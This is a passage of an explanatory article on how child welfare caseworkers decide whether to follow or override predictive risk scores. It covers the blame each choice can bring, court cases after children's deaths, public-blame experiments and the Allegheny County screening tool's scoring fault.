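# Following or overriding a risk score: the responsibility of social workers in child welfare and housing benefits

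## How a risk score enters a caseworker's decision, and why either choice can be blamed

Child protection agencies receive far more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than they can investigate, so someone has to decide which families get a visit. In parts of the United States and a few other countries, agencies now give that person a risk score, a number computed from stored records that ranks a family by the predicted chance of some bad outcome. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical formula that analysts fit to old cases whose outcomes are known and then apply to new ones. Benefit agencies use similar scores to choose which claims to check more closely.

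A risk score seldom settles a case by itself. A caseworker, who may be a hotline screener, social worker or benefit officer, can follow the score or override it by deciding against what the score or a rule attached to it recommends. If she follows a score that is too high, she puts a family through an investigation it did not need. If she overrides a high score and a child then comes to harm, the file shows that she set aside a warning. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes child protection agencies as being in a "double-bind" between keeping families together and protecting children. Agencies faced this bind long before they had scores, but a score adds a number recorded before anyone knew how the case would end.

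### From the hotline call to the decision

Most reports to American child welfare agencies come through a telephone hotline. The caseworker can screen a report in, which sends it for an investigation or a milder assessment, or screen it out, which closes it. Agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures. Local rates vary, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) puts the rate at about 30 percent in one large Colorado county.

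Suppose a kindergarten teacher calls the hotline about a five-year-old boy. He has come to school hungry and in dirty clothes for two weeks, and on Friday his mother smelled of alcohol when she picked him up. The law requires teachers, doctors and police officers to report such suspicions. These mandated reporters made about three-quarters of the reports in the large western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Some may report every hint of trouble because they fear liability themselves, so worry about blame can increase the number of reports before any caseworker sees them.

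In that county, a hotline worker writes up the call and a supervisor sorts it. A report of an infant locked in a car goes straight to a caseworker on duty or to the police. Calls that clearly allege no maltreatment go to another office or are not passed on. The boy's case falls in between, so it goes to a screening team of one supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who have an hour for up to four reports. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline screener makes the choice instead.

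Either way, caseworkers decide quickly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on their first discussion. The rules did not let them postpone a decision.

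The caseworker handling the boy's case has the teacher's account, any earlier reports on the family and their outcomes, and the parents' criminal and court records. She also has knowledge that isn't in any database. The Douglas County caseworkers trusted statements from nurses and police officers more than those from parents in the middle of a divorce. They also knew which local services a family could turn to and what to reasonably expect of a child at a given age. But callers often leave out key details or never knew them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) cites this as a reason many jurisdictions gave their call workers access to criminal and public assistance databases.

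The score is calculated only from databases of that kind. The Douglas County model had 460 predictors, and the report under discussion was not one of them. The hunger, dirty clothes and alcohol at the school gate therefore don't affect the boy's score. He will probably get a low score if his household has no history with the agency, and a high one if his older sister was the subject of five reports.

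Some overrides are plainly correct because the legal grounds for an investigation depend on the conduct the caller describes, while the model predicts what will happen over the next two years. Grimon and Mills give two examples from caseworkers' training. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history will likely score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

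Between those clear cases the caseworker has discretion, which is the freedom to decide an individual case within the rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky based his account of "street-level bureaucracy" on this discretion, arguing that policy in welfare offices, schools and police forces is in practice what front-line staff make of it. Discretion lets a caseworker fit the decision to the family, but it also lets two caseworkers treat the same family differently, which is one reason agencies adopt scores.

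A caseworker can also stop using her discretion through automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation even when available information indicates that it is wrong. In *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on the British government's Supporting Families blog, Thea Snow imagines a London social worker who hears that a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The tool rates the risk as low, and the social worker closes the case despite her misgivings.

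### What the number predicts

An agency would like to know which children will suffer serious harm. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, point out that nobody can observe the risk of future maltreatment directly, so developers train their models to predict a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for that harm. Some models predict a new report to the hotline. The Colorado models predict whether the agency will remove the child from home and place them in foster care within two years. Grimon and Mills defend that choice by arguing that placement, though it involves discretion, is one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's records.

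Developers sort the predicted probabilities into twenty groups, numbered 1 to 20. In Douglas County, a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance of placement within two years, and scores below 9 meant less than 5 percent. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a 20 meant 48 percent and a 15 meant only 14 percent, although 15 out of 20 sounds like 75 percent. The screens in both counties also displayed the percentages, but caseworkers talked only about the score.

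When a household has several children, the highest score tends to be used for all of them. In the Allegheny system that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes, the caseworker saw the highest score that either of two models gave any child on the report, so the score shown for a toddler could be based on a teenager's record.

Any such model mislabels many families. A false positive is a family that the score flags although the predicted outcome would not occur, and a false negative is one that it fails to flag although the outcome does occur. If 35 percent of children with the top score enter foster care, the score is a false positive for the other 65 percent. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for their county's model, which means that about three times in four, a randomly chosen child whom the agency later placed has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen child whom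 it did not.

Placement, the outcome discussed so far, is the agency's own decision. The agency can remove a child who would have been safe at home, or leave one who was not. As Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) explain in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, a caseworker needs to know the risk to the child if she screens the report out. This is the probability of Y⁰ given X, where X is the family's records and Y⁰ is the outcome without an investigation. A standard model instead estimates the probability of Y given X, where Y is the outcome that followed whatever the agency did. Placement data cannot supply Y⁰, because the agency removes children only after investigating and so observes placement only in the cases it investigates.

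Coston and colleagues therefore used a different outcome, a new hotline report within six months, which can follow either decision. They first ran a simulation in which intervention cut the chance of a bad outcome to a tenth. Without intervention, 40 percent of the simulated cases would have gone badly, but only 17 percent did in the recorded data. They then trained a standard model and a model of risk without an investigation on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. The standard model gave low scores to families whom earlier investigations and services had probably helped. If it had been used to pick which half of the calls to investigate, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement. The model of risk without an investigation would have selected 73 percent of those cases for investigation.

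A score can be too low for families whom an agency used to help and too high for those whom public agencies used to watch. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, examined the Allegheny model's records for 2010 to 2014. Among referred households with at least one Black member, 97 percent had a record of ever being eligible for some public benefit, compared with 80 percent of other households. For time in the county jail, the shares were 65 and 40 percent, and for juvenile probation, 27 and 9 percent. Such records can raise a score, and they never expire. Families who pay for private psychiatric or addiction treatment probably leave no equivalent record. Not all of the records were needed for accuracy. When the auditors refitted the model without the probation records, its AUC went from 0.739 to 0.737.

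A parent can get a higher risk score because more officials see her. If two mothers treat their children alike but one relies on public clinics and benefits, more officials see that mother, so more of them report her. An agency that investigates her more often has more occasions to remove her child. A model trained to predict removals then gives weight to clinic and benefit records. Its scores prompt further investigations, and the results become data for the next version, a feedback loop that the ACLU also describes. Munro (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, cites evidence that official records are skewed from the start. Surveys that ask adults about their childhoods find much more maltreatment than the authorities know of, and it is less concentrated in poor and ethnic minority families than in official records.

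Grimon and Mills, however, compared scores with hospital records that the developers never had, and found that children with higher scores went on to have more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. The pattern held across the racial, ethnic, gender and income groups they examined. This makes it hard to argue that the scores measure only surveillance. But a score of 20 can still mean less danger in one group than in another, even if it means more danger than a 10 in every group.

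### Four ways the decision can turn out

Say that the boy's score is 20. The caseworker chooses before she can know which column of the table she is in.

| | Without help, the child would come to harm | The child would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the score and screens in | The investigation may prevent the harm. The agency may see a confirmed case. Nobody sees the injury that did not happen. | Needless investigation. The family sees it and bears it. The agency sees an allegation it could not confirm, which looks like ordinary caution. |
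| She overrides the score and screens out | Missed harm. If it is grave, supervisors, official reviewers and the press can all see it, together with the score. | Correct decision. Nobody notices. The family often never learns that anyone reported it. |

Needless investigations and missed harm are both errors, but they leave very different evidence. Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to over-investigate, because failing to prevent a calamity is likely to bring bad publicity and political pressure. An investigation that finds nothing is burdensome and often stigmatizing for the family, but it is hard for an outsider to call it a mistake, since maltreatment may have happened without leaving proof. Harm is also missed in far more cases than those that become scandals. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children first confirmed as victims in California between 2014 and 2019 had been the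 subject of an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

When the score is low, a caseworker who follows it and screens out the report can point to the number if the child is later harmed. Munro warns of people who let a tool make the hard decision to avoid responsibility for it. If the caseworker overrides the low score and the investigation finds nothing, she has sent an investigator to a family's home against the recommendation, though few people besides the family will blame her.

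The score also tends to stay in the file. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams wrote it into their meeting notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. Eiermann and colleagues recorded one Douglas County team worrying that a supervisor would reverse their screen-out "because of the score". Some agencies, including Allegheny County, use a mandatory screen-in, which labels the highest-scoring reports and allows caseworkers to screen them out only with a supervisor's approval.

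### How lopsided blame moves the threshold

A small calculation illustrates how the imbalance works, using placement percentages from Douglas County and invented weights for blame.

Let p be the chance that the child comes to harm if the caseworker screens the report out. Count the blame for a needless investigation as 1 and the blame for an override followed by harm as r, and assume that the two correct decisions bring no blame. Screening out then carries an expected blame of p × r, and screening in carries 1 − p. A caseworker who cared only about protecting herself would screen out when

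p × r < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1/(1 + r).

If both errors brought equal blame, r would be 1 and she would screen out any family with a risk below 50 percent. The threshold drops to 17 percent when r is 5 and to about 5 percent when r is 20. If we treat the placement rate as p for now, she investigates a family with a score of 20 once r exceeds 1.9. She can comfortably screen out families with scores below 9 when r is 5, but some of them are close to the threshold when r is 20.

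A recorded warning raises r. Munro describes how people look back after a tragedy, find the point where a different action would have changed the outcome, and, through hindsight bias, overestimate how obvious that action looked at the time. A score of 20 in the meeting notes makes the action seem even more obvious. If the record raises r from 5 to 20, a family with a 10 percent risk is investigated instead of screened out, though nothing about the family has changed. A low score can reduce r by protecting the caseworker from blame. If r falls to 2, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and a child whose injuries alone suggest a 20 percent risk gets no visit.

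A high r can be justified. If missing real harm is twenty times worse than investigating a safe family, the public should want a threshold near 5 percent and accept about twenty needless investigations for each useful one among cases near that threshold. But r measures blame, which may not match the harm done. Caseworkers hear little about how a needless investigation affects a family. Munro calls child protection agencies "risk-to-self averse", meaning that workers protect themselves by shifting risk onto families or onto the colleagues to whom they refer cases. Agencies also cannot visit everyone, so an investigator sent to one house out of caution is unavailable for another.

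Treating placement as equivalent to harm simplified the calculation, but it affects the result. Newspapers report deaths and grave injuries, which are much rarer than placements. If one in fifty of the children expected to be placed would otherwise suffer harm of that kind, the 35 percent would fall to 0.7 percent, and a caseworker concerned only with self-protection would investigate only if r exceeded about 140. It could be that high, because the blame for a needless investigation is often close to zero.

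Suppose the score overstates the risk for one group of families, so that a score of 20 implies a 35 percent risk when theirs is really 20 percent. In the simple version, in which placement counts as harm, if the agency investigates 100 of these families, 80 of the visits are needless, compared with the 65 implied by the score. With r = 3, the caseworker's threshold is 25 percent, so she investigates these families but would screen them out if she knew their actual risk. With r = 5, the threshold is 17 percent and she would investigate either way. She therefore has less reason to find out whether the score is fair when she faces more blame for a miss.

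Suppose she suspects the bias anyway and wants to prove it. She screens in one such family, and the child stays at home. That would happen 80 percent of the time if she is right and 65 percent of the time if the score is right, so this one case is almost no evidence either way. If she overrides the score and the child comes to harm, people will conclude that the score was right, although by her own estimate one such override in five would end that way. Distinguishing 80 percent from 65 percent at the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance, 80 percent power) takes about 70 families from the group, all with the same score, each followed for two years. Caseworkers in Haim and Vaithianathan's county sit on screening teams several times a month. At three sessions a month and four reports a session, if one report in twenty gets the top score of 20, she would see about seven top-scoring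 families a year across all groups.

The agency and the model's designers have enough records to run that test, but the caseworker does not. She may be blamed for an error that only they could have found. That could make her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. If the agency and designers never ran the test, there may be a responsibility gap, where nobody had both the knowledge and the control needed to be fairly blamed for the harm.

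Even the agency could misread its own records, because the scores can affect how many children enter foster care. A child enters care only after an investigation, and an investigator who visits a family may find grounds for removal that would otherwise have gone unseen. If inflated scores send more investigators to one group, more of its children will enter care, and the group's placement rate can rise from 20 percent towards the 35 percent that the score implied.

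## What happens to caseworkers after a child's death or a wrongful investigation

Prosecutors in California and Illinois have brought criminal charges against caseworkers after a child's death, the most severe consequence a caseworker can face. In both cases, a parent killed a child after the agency had closed the child's case. The evidence in each included a structured assessment, a form that turns the caseworker's own answers into a finding about risk or safety. Neither form was a predictive risk model, but the two cases are a guide to how courts might treat a recorded warning.

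### Gabriel Fernandez: a high score and a supervisor's override

In October 2012, seven-year-old Gabriel Fernandez went to live with his mother and her boyfriend in Palmdale, Los Angeles County. That month he told his teacher that his mother had hit him with a belt buckle until he bled, and the teacher called the hotline. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Bom v. Superior Court* (2020), caseworker Stefanie Rodriguez visited the home, where Gabriel took back his story and his siblings denied any abuse. The teacher later phoned Rodriguez about Gabriel's "busted lip", and then about his swollen, bruised face, which he blamed on a BB gun. Each time the family had another explanation. Rodriguez recorded the physical abuse as inconclusive, and her supervisor, Kevin Bom, approved the family's transfer to a unit that offers voluntary services.

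The county assessed the family's risk three times, rating it "very high" in December and "high" in February. In March 2013 the mother refused further services, and Patricia Clement, the caseworker in the new unit, recommended closing the case. Her closing assessment produced a score of six, which again meant "high". The department's rules allowed a case at that level to close only if a supervisor used a "discretionary override". Her supervisor, Gregory Merritt, used it to lower the level to "moderate". He wrote that the mother was providing a safe home, that her boyfriend had become a caring parent to the children, and that the children were going to school and receiving counseling. The department closed the case in April. In late May Gabriel arrived at an emergency room with skull fractures, burns and BB pellets in his body, and he died the next day.

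Of the cases discussed here, this one comes closest to punishment for an override, but the score came from Clement's own answers. She had indicated that the mother had no mental health issues, although the mother had told Rodriguez about her anxiety and depression. Prosecutors said that many entries in the accompanying safety assessment were false, and that accurate ones would have kept the case open. A caseworker who fills in such a form can move the result towards the decision she already wants. She can't do that when a model computes the score from stored records, so she can only disagree by overriding it.

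Prosecutors charged all four in March 2016, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Appeals Court Refuses to Reconsider Dismissed Charges Against Social Workers*. Each faced one felony count of child abuse and one of falsifying public records. The override was part of the prosecutors' account, but it was not itself an offense.

The appeal court threw out both charges in January 2020 without deciding whether closing the case had been reasonable. To convict the four caseworkers of child abuse for failing to act, prosecutors had to show the caseworkers had a duty to control Gabriel's abusers, or had care or custody of him. California law says a social worker "may" take an endangered child into custody, which the court read as a power, not a duty. None of the four had lived with Gabriel, fed him or looked after him. The records charge failed because the statute covers only public "officers",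 and the court held that the four were ordinary county employees.

The majority also argued that criminal liability for discretionary decisions would lead social workers to consider their own legal risk before the child's interests. Justice Chaney, who dissented in part, agreed that the child abuse charge had to be dismissed but would have let the falsification charge go to trial. In her view, the ruling had "encouraged DCFS and its social workers to cover their tracks". The two concerns are compatible, since caseworkers may decide defensively if they expect punishment for honest mistakes, and may falsify records if they expect no punishment for doing so.

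The court refused the district attorney's request to reconsider, and a trial judge formally dismissed the charges that July (*Charges dismissed against social workers linked to Gabriel Fernandez's killing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). By then the four had faced felony charges for more than four years, and no jury had considered whether Merritt's reasons for the override were honest or sensible.

### AJ Freund: a safety assessment that left out the danger

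On December 18, 2018, a police officer in Crystal Lake, Illinois, took five-year-old AJ Freund and his younger brother into protective custody. She had seen a bruise from AJ's hip to his ribs, and urine and feces on the floor of the house. This was the state's third investigation concerning AJ, who had been born with opiates in his system and had spent about a year and a half in foster care. *People v. Acosta* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2026) describes how the caseworker, Carlos Acosta, let protective custody lapse within hours, on condition that a doctor look at the bruise.

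AJ told the emergency doctor that a belt had made the mark, and added, "Maybe mommy didn't mean to hurt me." The doctor told Acosta that she was not a specialist in such injuries and asked him to arrange a forensic examination and interview. Acosta arranged neither and left AJ's statement out of his report. He and his supervisor closed the case as unfounded on January 4, and AJ's mother beat him to death in April.

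Acosta indicated on a safety assessment, the Child Endangerment Risk Assessment Protocol, that nobody in the home had been violent or out of control. The form covers harm that could happen immediately or in the near future. A retired supervisor from the department testified that a properly completed form would have recorded a violent person who had harmed the child, a caregiver who had failed to protect him, and substance abuse. The trial judge called the assessment "pure fiction". The appeal judges treated the false entries as proof that Acosta knew of the danger, reasoning that he would not have hidden it otherwise.

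In Los Angeles a supervisor overrode the form's warning, while in Illinois the form gave no warning because the caseworker had left out the facts that would have produced one. A score computed from the family's records might have put a warning in Acosta's file that he could not remove, but it still would not have reflected the bruise or what the boy said.

The judge convicted Acosta of child endangerment in October 2023. He sentenced Acosta to six months in jail and 30 months of probation, when the maximum was ten years in prison, according to the Daily Herald's *AJ Freund DCFS caseworker gets 6 months in jail*. He acquitted the supervisor, Andrew Polovin, because he could not tell how much Polovin had known about the abuse, CBS News reported. Acosta had texted Polovin a photograph of the bruise along with AJ's remark about a dog. Polovin replied five minutes later, "Looks nasty, but if that's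 what the kid says." The retired supervisor had testified that letting custody lapse is ultimately a supervisor's decision, but a criminal conviction required knowledge, and the caseworker, who had met the family, knew the most.

Shaw Local's *Conviction of DCFS case worker in death of Crystal Lake's AJ Freund* (2026) calls the prosecution rare. The appeal judges upheld the conviction in March 2026 because they read Illinois statutes as giving Acosta a duty to protect AJ, whereas the California court had found only a power to do so. But they also wrote that caseworkers should "rarely" face criminal liability for discretionary decisions about removal or placement, and that courts owe great deference to most judgment calls. Acosta lost that deference by misstating facts and refusing to investigate.

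A caseworker who overrides a score and truthfully writes down why is therefore in a much better position than Acosta was. She is still at some risk, because a prosecutor may dispute her reasons. One of the reasons Merritt wrote down was that the children were going to school, but prosecutors later said that Gabriel had missed 37 of 121 school days.

### The Hackneys: parents who could not see their score

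Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with intellectual disabilities who live near Pittsburgh, took their seven-month-old daughter to a pediatrician in 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. The doctor diagnosed dehydration and recommended a hospital evaluation (Ward, 2024, *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*). Within weeks an Allegheny County caseworker opened an investigation, and the county soon placed the baby with foster parents. When the family tried to get her back, the caseworker apologized and told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The law review article *Under the Watchful Eye of All* quotes the remark.

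Associated Press reporters had obtained the data behind several child welfare tools and found that some flag whether parents have disabilities. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that lawyers from the US Justice Department contacted the family's attorney, Robin Frank. Frank then filed a complaint alleging disability discrimination. She filed or helped with similar claims for two other local families, whose cases involved mental health conditions and addiction.

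The Associated Press' *Potential bias in child welfare algorithm* says the AP's reporting led the department to open a civil rights investigation, while the ABA Journal says the department was considering a formal one. No finding is publicly known. The Hackneys sued the county's child welfare office in March 2024, and the outcome of that suit is not publicly known either.

It is hard to tell whether the score harmed the family. The baby was severely dehydrated and malnourished when she reached the hospital, according to Youth Today's version of the AP story, so the hospital's concerns could have led to an investigation whatever the score was. The parents can't settle the question because officials won't tell them the score, according to KTVZ's version. The caseworker's remark suggests that the score still influenced how she talked about the family after the screening decision it was built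 for, but doesn't establish that the score led to the removal.

The same secrecy affects other families. The Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that AP's reporters could not identify a single family that the Allegheny tool had flagged for mandatory investigation, because family courts are closed and their records sealed. Frank recalled a judge who demanded a family's score, and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, also worried that parents who saw their scores might stop seeking help. These reasons may be sincere, but the county says caseworkers are "ultimately responsible" for screening decisions because they can override the tool, while it withholds the evidence a family would need to argue that the tool was at fault.

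### What the law covers and what it leaves open

A caseworker's main protection is immunity, which shields her from legal liability for certain acts. Illinois gives anyone who takes part in a child abuse investigation in good faith immunity from civil and criminal liability, except for willful or wanton misconduct. Pennsylvania has a similar statute. The Illinois judges recount that a Pennsylvania court applied it in *Commonwealth v. Kiessling* (2025) to child protection workers facing felony charges. Prosecutors had accused the workers of failing to tell a court about a pending drug and alcohol investigation of a mother. That court returned her baby, and she murdered the child a week later.

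Illinois also has a separate immunity for removing a child in good faith. The appeal judges noted that it would probably have protected Acosta if he had kept AJ in custody. The statutes protect caseworkers who decide honestly, whether or not they remove the child, but only removal has its own specific protection.

In civil lawsuits under the US Constitution, by contrast, caseworkers are more exposed for wrongly removing a child than for failing to protect one. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected an abused boy's claim for damages against social workers who may have known of the danger but had not created it. Parents have a stronger claim if a caseworker takes their child without a court order and without reasonable cause to believe that the child is in imminent danger. *Texas took this Dallas couple's newborn baby for 3 weeks* (Osibamowo, 2026) describes a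 recent case in which a judge said that the state had violated the couple's rights. The parents had also complained that the child welfare department put them on an abuse and neglect registry without a clear way to appeal. The department says the process is working as it should.

This legal risk does little to discourage hotline caseworkers from opening needless investigations. A caseworker who follows a high score sends an investigator to the family's home, but someone else later decides whether to remove the child, so the family has little to sue the caseworker for.

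If a suit succeeds, the employer often pays the damages, which is called indemnity. California's Government Code generally requires indemnity when a public employee is sued over something she did within the scope of her job. Indemnity doesn't help a caseworker who is sentenced to jail. Indemnity and immunity also don't guarantee that a caseworker keeps her job, or her license if she has one. The California judges wrote that social workers who neglect their duties may face consequences other than criminal liability for child abuse.

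These protections don't extend to press coverage either. ABC7 Chicago's *Former Illinois DCFS worker sentenced to 6 months in jail* reported a state investigator's testimony at Acosta's sentencing. She said that he had worn an earring with a middle finger on it when she questioned him after AJ's death, and that his work phone password spelled "Apathy". Employees of his old department defended him, and the headline of Shaw Local's *DCFS employees support AJ Freund caseworker after jailing* (2024) quotes the complaint that people don't understand "the trauma we deal with". Colleagues who follow such a case learn what can happen to them after a death, but may never read the appeal judges' assurances about good faith.

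No caseworker in these cases is known to have been punished for following or overriding a machine-learned score, and no other such case is widely known. One may exist, since a reprimand or quiet dismissal may never become public. For now, caseworkers' dilemma over whether to follow a score comes from the blame they expect rather than from known punishments.

### Does the public blame an override more?

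Caseworkers might be wrong about how following or overriding a risk score affects the blame they face. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the usual assumption that following an algorithm reduces blame and overriding it increases blame. They asked Americans to read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. In every version of the story, the driver then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian.

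In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. The researchers pooled two samples of 923 and 1,842 people.

Respondents blamed the judge slightly more when there was algorithmic advice, whether the judge followed or overrode it. Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm raised blame by 9 percent of the scale, or less than one point out of ten, and overriding it raised blame by about 6 percent. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Respondents put some blame on the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less.

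A second study with 1,423 respondents kept only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. This time, neither following nor overriding the algorithm changed blame significantly compared with deciding alone. Ozer and colleagues had already warned that the effects in their first study were small and might not replicate, so the safest reading is that algorithmic advice made little or no difference to blame.

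Respondents differed in ways that average does not show. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the people who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. Some respondents also objected when the judge followed the algorithm, because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. The researchers were cautious about this second result because the statistical method behind it is easily confounded. These differences could matter more to a caseworker than the average, because a random sample of the public will not judge her case. Her supervisors work for an agency that chose to adopt the score, and they may well trust it more than most people do.

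The study is relevant to only part of the blame calculation in the previous section. In that calculation, a recorded warning quadrupled the blame for a missed harm, and these results show no sign of so large an increase among the general public. But every version of the story ended with a death. Respondents never judged someone who had jailed a harmless defendant, so the study doesn't measure how much more people blame a missed harm than a needless intervention. That difference could be large even with no algorithm involved.

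Officials may also act on a mistaken belief about blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from the scoring system made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. The survey suggests that the public would not blame them less, but judges who don't know that would still act on the expectation.

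Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed or defied advice to behave selfishly or generously. They assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. When someone had followed selfish advice, the averages were 35.7 for AI and 37.8 for a human, on a scale where higher numbers put more responsibility on the adviser. The source of the advice made no difference to how much they punished the person who followed it. Participants were evidently more willing to assign an adviser some responsibility than to excuse the person who made the decision.

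In *The algorithm let them do it*, by contrast, participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. A human adviser's contribution had about the same effect. The scenarios involved courts, hiring, admissions and health care, and in each the result suggested a biased decision. The type of harm may explain the conflict with Ozer and colleagues, who asked about a death. A biased decision is more like a needless investigation of a family whose group the score rates too high. If both findings carry over to child welfare, a caseworker who follows a score would be blamed somewhat less for an unfair investigation, but little or no less for a child's death, which would give her one more reason to screen in.

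### Pressure from politicians

Elected officials can impose consequences that survey respondents cannot, and they often direct them at the caseworker's superiors. After Malayshia Allford was killed, a Philadelphia council member called for new leadership at the city's child welfare department (Lee, 2026, *Philly City Council questions child welfare leadership after Malayshia Allford's murder*). Managers who could lose their jobs over a closed case have a reason to watch how their staff close cases.

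In December 2025, a Kentucky legislative oversight committee asked its staff to explain how the state handles reports of maltreatment. The resulting report, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, was adopted in October 2026. Intake workers use a structured tool that applies set criteria to the allegations and produces an automated recommendation, and the process provides for consultation before the final decision. A caseworker there can therefore face a recorded recommendation even without a predictive risk model.

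The memorandum lists three common criticisms of this process. The first two are that the screening criteria are narrower than the state's legal definition of maltreatment and that the agency does not link repeated reports about the same family. If these are right, caseworkers close reports they should investigate. The third is that screeners of neglect reports fail to distinguish neglect from poverty, which would mean that caseworkers investigate families who only need money or services. A predictive risk model would help with the unlinked reports, because it counts a family's earlier reports automatically. But if it also draws on benefit records, as the Allegheny model did, it could worsen the confusion between poverty and neglect.

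## Allegheny County: decisions made on faulty scores

Until February 2019, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often caused hotline caseworkers, who did not know about the fault, to see the wrong risk score. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and checked whether the caseworkers' decisions matched the correct scores or the ones they had seen. This comparison provides evidence of what caseworkers do when a score is wrong, which surveys about blame can't show.

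### The tool as the county launched it

The county's hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive risk model, in August 2016. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology had fitted the model to nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014. The county's data system links records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and the county jail. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool used more than 100 facts about each child on a report.

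The tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score, so a high number did not necessarily mean a high chance of placement. If a toddler scored 6 for placement and 9 for a new report, and her teenage half-brother scored 12 and 17, the caseworker saw 17, which reflected the brother's chance of being reported again.

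A placement score of 18 or more for any child triggered a mandatory screen-in label. The county set that threshold to catch as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. A supervisor could override the label but had to document the decision. Because the label depended only on the placement score, a family could score 20 for the likelihood of a new report and still not receive the label.

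Formally, the hotline screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Investigators never see the score. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse such as bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the tool matters mainly for reports of neglect and other less specific risks, where the county has a choice. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017.

Before the tool, screeners could open the same records but struggled to read and weigh them all. When the developers scored old reports, they found that screeners had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures depend on the model's ranking being correct, but its AUC for placement was only 0.70. The county had earlier published a higher AUC, which it corrected after finding a problem in how the developers had split their data.

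### Later versions and present use

| | What the tool predicts | Reports marked for investigation | Reports marked for closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, August 2016 to November 2018 | Placement and a new report | Any child has a placement score of 18 or more | None |
| Version 2, from December 2018 | Placement | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less, with every child 12 or older |
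| Rules in April 2024 | Placement | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, with every child 7 or older |

The developers stopped predicting new reports because those scores were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect. For Version 2 they also removed public benefit records and most mental health and addiction records, and added birth records. Screeners asked for the current allegation to count towards the score, and the developers agreed. A third version was producing scores by July 2019.

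When a report meets one of the current rules, the caseworker sees "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects the matching decision. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

The tool was still in use in late October 2026. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that staff use the score alongside their own expertise to choose between an investigation, services and less intrusive support. It also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This is less precise than the technical documents, where the model predicts placement.

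### How the fault changed the scores

When a screener ran the tool, it looked up the family's history in the county's databases, and some of these lookups wrongly returned zero. A mother with four earlier reports could be scored as if she had none. The county has since explained that, for some variables, the tool searched finalized data tables while the data were still in temporary ones during a call. That could produce this kind of error. Separately, newborns' scores appeared as 0 for the first four months.

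For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores with the correct inputs. This let them compare the score a caseworker saw (the shown score) with the one she should have seen (the repaired score). Some differences had a legitimate cause, such as staff later changing who was listed as the alleged perpetrator.

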